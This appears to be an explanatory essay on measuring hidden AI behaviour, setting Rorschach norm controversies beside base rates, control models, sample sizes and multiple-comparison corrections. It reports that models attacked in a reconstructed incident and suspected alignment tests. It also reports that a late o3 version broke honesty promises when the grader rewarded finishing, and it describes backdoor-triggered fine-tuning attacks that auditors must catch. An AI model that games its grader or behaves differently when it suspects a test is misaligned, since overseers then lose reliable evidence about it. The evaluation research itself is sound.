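GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 look equally safe here, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed too difficult. In the reconstruction of the July incident, where an attack was already well under way, it often went ahead. Claude Mythos 5.1 also often attacked in the reconstruction, despite its rate of 0.3 percent in the challenges. A developer with only the challenge results would have expected both models to behave much better than they did once the preparations were complete.

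These results come from simulations, and the models sometimes recognized them as such. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, which may explain some of their restraint. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, but when it was asked an open question afterwards about what the test was for, its answers identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45 percent of the time.

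### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Some dispositions can't be detected from ordinary answers, however many a researcher collects. For example, one model might do what its developers intend, while another might do whatever it expects the grader, the automated system that scores its answers in training, to reward. Both models will write the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

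Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style. If f is the style and R the rate at which it appears, then

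gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A positive gap means that the model favours the style that the grader prefers. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model cannot produce the gap by imitating a description of itself. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither had merits that could explain the choice.

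The experiment depends on teaching the model two opposing beliefs. In early experiments the team taught models about only one party's preference, and the results were useless. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted it. A shift towards the grader's style could also come from a model that assumes users want whatever the grader rewards. Teaching the model that users and the grader prefer opposite styles rules out that explanation.

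Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had been trained to please. They then applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it had to break that promise to complete the work.

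| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the preferences are reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the 9 percent figure would have thought the model trustworthy. Its written reasoning would have been a less consistent guide. On a separate set of tests, two versions from the same run discussed their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

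Unlike a vague prompt, the method requires retraining the model, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial chatbot. The retraining may also have side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies cancels such effects only if they are equally strong in both. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might follow its grader in programming and its users in conversation.

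Above all, a contrastive test can only examine a conflict that someone has thought of. Højmark's team had to suspect that graders mattered before writing thousands of documents about them. Vague prompts and open questions can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for, and they work through an ordinary chat window without altering the model. For example, someone who had just trained a model to write faulty code would have had little reason to check its views on enslaving humans, and the answers surprised the researchers who collected them.

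## Base rates, norms and control models

The remarks about enslaving humans stood out because the original GPT-4o never made any. To interpret an answer, a tester needs to know how often models without the trait give it, and how common the trait is. Even a test that separates two groups quite well can mislead people who ignore these figures when judging a single case.

Published studies of projective tests and child sexual abuse found an average gap of 0.51 standard deviations between the scores of abused children and others. In a study of several hundred children, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and a clinician sets the cut-off so that 5 percent of the other children score above it, only about 13 percent of the abused children will score above it too. Abused children would then make up 72 percent of those above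 the cut-off in a study with equal groups, but only 12 percent where one child in 20 has been abused.

### What Meehl and Rosen asked of a test

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argue in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test has to at least produce more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rate alone. If 1 percent of models have a hidden behaviour, a person who assumes that no model has it will be right 99 percent of the time without testing any.

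Two figures describe how well a test does. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the trait that it flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the trait that it clears. Then

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For an audit of language models, a reasonable sensitivity to try is 58 percent, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. The specificity of 95 percent is purely an assumption. These rates give the following results for 10,000 models.

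| | Half of the models have the behaviour | One in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,900 | 58 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 10% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 76.5% | 94.6% |
| Share right if everyone calls every model clean | 50% | 99% |

The same audit meets Meehl and Rosen's standard in only one of the two columns. With these error rates, more than about 8 percent of models must have the behaviour for the audit to make fewer mistakes than calling every model clean.

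That standard treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. A flag in the last column still raises the probability from 1 to 10 percent. If the behaviour is dangerous, that increase justifies further investigation, but 10 percent is far too low to report that the model has it.

The middle column shows the equal-sized groups that Lilienfeld and colleagues criticize because an even split is the most favourable for prediction. Researchers who study people whose condition is already known learn how often people with the condition show the sign. A clinician needs the reverse, the probability that someone with the sign has the condition. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues treat the two as the same number. In both columns of the table, 58 percent of people with the condition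 show the sign, but the probability that someone with the sign has the condition falls from 92 to 10 percent.

### Audits that included clean models

AuditBench cannot provide the missing specificity, because every model its investigator examined had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used the untrained Llama only to check how strongly the other models showed their behaviours. The investigator also had no way to report that a model was clean. The 58 percent is not strictly a sensitivity, because the investigator had ten guesses.

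Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, included clean models. Fine-tuning services let customers train a company's model further on their own data, and the team wanted to catch customers who use them to remove the model's safeguards. They prepared eight such attacks and five harmless models trained on material such as protein data and text in Kashmiri. An auditor model could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The team ran 20 audits per model.

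With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor flagged 56.2 percent of the audits of attacks and 1 of the 100 audits of harmless models. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2 percent. A single false alarm is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 5.4 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 100 audits covered only five models. If one customer in 100 were an attacker, 36 percent of flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but only about 10 percent would be correct at 5.4 percent.

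When the auditor could only question the models, it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless model about 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It had the original model as a control and could put every question to it as well. But many of the attacks work only with a particular code or trigger phrase, which the auditor had little chance of finding without the training data.

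Some of the false alarms were partly true. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully, and even ordinary training can weaken a model's safeguards. A "clean" model in such a study is one that nobody deliberately damaged, but it may still have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their investigators may have found real quirks of the original Llama that nobody planted.

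### Healthy people who looked disturbed

Psychologists use norms, which describe how scores are distributed in a reference group, to tell which scores are unusual. Supporters of the Comprehensive System regarded its norms, based on 700 adults who were not patients, as one of its great strengths.

In 1999 Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian gave the Rorschach to 123 adults in California. None had ever been in a psychiatric hospital, and none had received psychological treatment in the previous two years. About one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. Twenty-nine percent saw at least one reflection in the blots, supposedly a rare sign of narcissism, compared with 7 percent in Exner's sample. A later study tested 100 children whose parents rated their behaviour as healthier than average. The researchers wrote that, by Exner's norms, the children's distortion of reality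 and faulty reasoning "approach psychosis".

Garb and colleagues report two further problems with the norms. They had combined 32 studies of non-patient adults, who looked more disturbed than the norms on all 14 scores examined, with a median gap of 0.73 standard deviations. Also, 221 of Exner's 700 records turned out to be duplicates, leaving 479 people. Counting records twice need not change an average much, so this error doesn't explain the gap, but it weakened confidence in the rest of the data.

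The norms affected the psychologist who could not get his licence back. He scored 4 on a measure of coping resources, more than two standard deviations below Exner's average. The Californian volunteers averaged 6.26 with a standard deviation of 3.71, so he was only about 0.6 standard deviations below their average. Two samples of older adults averaged 4.8 and 4.6.

In *A comment on "The misperception of psychopathology"*, Exner (2001) attributed some of the Californian differences to how many answers people gave. He conceded that the scores for how well answers fit the blots needed further investigation, but rejected the conclusion that his norms make healthy people look ill.

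Meyer (2001) made a fuller defence in *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*. Exner had recruited 94 percent of his sample through jobs or social organisations and excluded anyone with a history of treatment, so they should look healthier than average. By contrast, about 48 percent of a representative American sample would have had a psychiatric disorder at some point. Meyer also found flaws in the 32 studies. At least five included current or former patients, and in one the researchers had deliberately deleted about half of each person's answers.

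Meyer found that the scoring rules had changed, so that only about half of the answers that counted as good fits in 1974 still did in 1995. This explains much of the gap in the scores for fit, but the practical problem remains. An examiner who scored a client by the new rules and compared the result with records scored by the old ones would see distortion that wasn't there.

The two sides also summarised the same international data differently. Across 69 scores, Meyer found that 2,125 volunteers from nine countries scored about 0.4 standard deviations less healthy than Exner's sample. The critics found a gap of about 0.8 on their 14 scores. They had chosen those scores partly because the Californians had deviated on them, so 0.8 exaggerates the problem for the test as a whole. But an examiner who relies on one of those scores doesn't benefit from the accuracy of the test's other scores.

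Meyer's average also put the volunteers at the same level as Exner's outpatients who were starting therapy. He thought a general population should look like this. If he was right, Exner's normative sample is a standard of good health, and many people fall short of it.

Later norms came much closer to the critics' figures. Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer's *Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System* (2007) combined 4,704 adult records from 17 countries. On average, 25 percent of people saw at least one reflection. The adult samples were similar enough that the team encouraged clinicians to use the new norms, but the results for children varied so much that they advised against using many of the scores to judge whether a child is disturbed. Giromini's *The Effects of Using the International Versus Comprehensive System Rorschach Norms* (2016) found that the old norms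 led to more pathological interpretations than the new ones, and described an ongoing debate about which set to use.

### The control model and the likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio shows how much damage a wrong norm does:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | trait) / P(answer | no trait)

Multiplying the earlier odds of the trait by this ratio gives the new odds, as in the calculation for prompts that look like tests.

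Suppose half of all narcissistic people see a reflection. If 7 percent of other people do, narcissistic people are about 7 times as likely to see one, and a reflection is decent evidence of narcissism. If 29 percent do, they are only 1.7 times as likely. An examiner who assumes 7 percent when the true figure is 29 percent will overestimate the evidence for narcissism, even if the figure for narcissistic people is right.

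For language models, the control model's rate is the denominator of this fraction. Many striking answers from chatbots are common. Many models compare time to a river, and chatbots from three companies told similar stories about being hurt by their training. If 20 percent of a model's stories feature an AI that fears being switched off, and 18 percent of the control's stories do, the ratio is 1.1, no matter how disturbing the stories are.

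Small ratios can add up over many answers. Suppose models with a hostile disposition make a hostile remark in 3 percent of answers to some prompt, and controls in 1 percent. One remark has a ratio of 3, enough to raise a probability of 1 percent to about 3. If each answer comes from a new conversation, the ratios multiply, so k hostile remarks in 300 answers give

(0.03 / 0.01)^k × (0.97 / 0.99)^(300 − k)

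Ten remarks in 300 answers give a likelihood ratio of about 160, which is strong evidence of the disposition. Three give a ratio of about 0.06, which is fairly strong evidence against it, because a control would produce three on average. Publishing only those three remarks, without the other 297 answers, would give readers the impression that the model has the disposition.

This calculation treats all controls as identical. If one ordinary model in 50 makes hostile remarks 3 percent of the time without the training in question, the ratio cannot exceed 50, even with a million answers. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of this model's rate, but finding out how unusual that rate is requires testing more control models.

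The best control differs from the tested model in only one respect. The original model is often the easiest to get, but any further training changes a model somewhat, so differences between the two may have little to do with what the training contained. A better control is a copy of the original given the same amount of training in the same format but without the suspicious content, such as Betley and colleagues' model trained on secure code. Testers should also use the same template, system prompt and sampling settings for both models.

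A control helps to establish what caused a behaviour, not whether the behaviour is acceptable. If a model and its control both flatter users in 40 percent of answers, the lack of a difference means the extra training probably didn't cause the flattery. The 40 percent rate still matters for a claim about how the model treats its users.

### How many answers a comparison needs

With 100 answers from each model, rates of 3 and 1 percent would produce about three hostile remarks and one. The control would do as badly as the tested model, or worse, about 22 percent of the time. A rough formula gives the number of answers that each model has to write:

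n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so two identical models would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the comparison will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| Tested model | Control model | Answers needed from each |
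|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 3% | 1% | about 770 |
| 3% | 2% | about 3,800 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 7,800 |

In each row except the third, the behaviour is three times as common in the tested model. The rarer the behaviour, the more answers the researcher needs to detect the same ratio.

The formula assumes independent answers, which is reasonable for one prompt in fresh conversations. For a conclusion about open-ended prompts in general, answers to the same prompt partly repeat each other. With m answers to each prompt, n answers are worth only

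n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from a model's reactions to particular prompts. Even if ρ is just 0.02, ten prompts can never be worth more than 500 independent answers, no matter how often the researcher repeats them. A hundred prompts with nine answers each are worth about 776.

### Many prompts, many traits and several guesses

Researchers who collect open-ended answers may be tempted to look for many traits at once. If they score 20 unrelated traits and test each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, even when the model and its control are identical. If they test each trait separately on each of 36 prompts, they make 720 comparisons and should expect about 36 false alarms.

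The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 traits, each comparison must be significant at the 0.25 percent level. Telling a rate of 3 percent from one of 1 percent then takes about 1,460 answers from each model instead of 770. This is feasible because researchers can score the same answers for every trait. With 720 comparisons, they need about 2,300 answers per prompt, or more than 80,000 from each model. Pooling the prompts reduces this number but can hide a behaviour that only one prompt elicits.

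Researchers who mainly want leads to follow up can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were identical. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. That comparison and all those before it count as findings. If the comparisons are independent, no more than about 5 percent of findings will be false on average.

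Splitting the work into two stages is often easier. Researchers can read a first batch of answers without a hypothesis, pick the one or two oddest patterns, and then collect new answers from both models to test only those. The new answers are essential because the patterns were picked from the first batch, which will therefore seem to confirm them.

An investigator who makes ten guesses per model has a similar advantage. Researchers can measure it by having the investigator make ten guesses about each clean model and counting how often at least one matches a behaviour on the list. If that happened 20 percent of the time, and lucky matches were independent of real detection, a success rate of 58 percent would correspond to real detection in about (0.58 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 47.5 percent, of runs. With less effort and no clean models, researchers can also compare the guesses about each model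 with the behaviours planted in the others, which shows how often vague or popular guesses match by luck.

### When there is no suitable control

Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot rarely have access to a version without the training they want to study. They can compare it with other companies' chatbots, much as examiners compare a client with norms, but the comparison group will be small. Each of 16 similar models has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring highest on any given trait, so across 20 traits an ordinary model can be expected to score highest on one or two. Several versions from one developer also add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

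An older version of the same chatbot is a closer match, but developers usually change many things between versions, so a difference in how two versions behave may not reveal which change caused it.

For some behaviours, the model can serve as its own control. A researcher who suspects favouritism can send the same essay for feedback many times and change only the author's employer. This requires no other model, but it can only detect behaviour that depends on the detail the researcher changes, so it would miss a chatbot that flatters everyone equally.

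Researchers can also test whether their prompts detect the suspected behaviour by planting it in an open-weight model and comparing that model with an unmodified copy. If the prompts miss the planted behaviour, an unremarkable result from the commercial chatbot is little evidence that the chatbot lacks it. Even a successful test doesn't show how often the prompts would give false positives on commercial models.

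A tester who has none of these can still report the rate and leave the cause open. If 23 of 770 answers contain a hostile remark, the model's rate under that prompt is about 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.4 percent. The tester can report this without a control model, but needs other models' rates to call it unusual, and a model that skipped a particular stage of training to attribute it to that stage.
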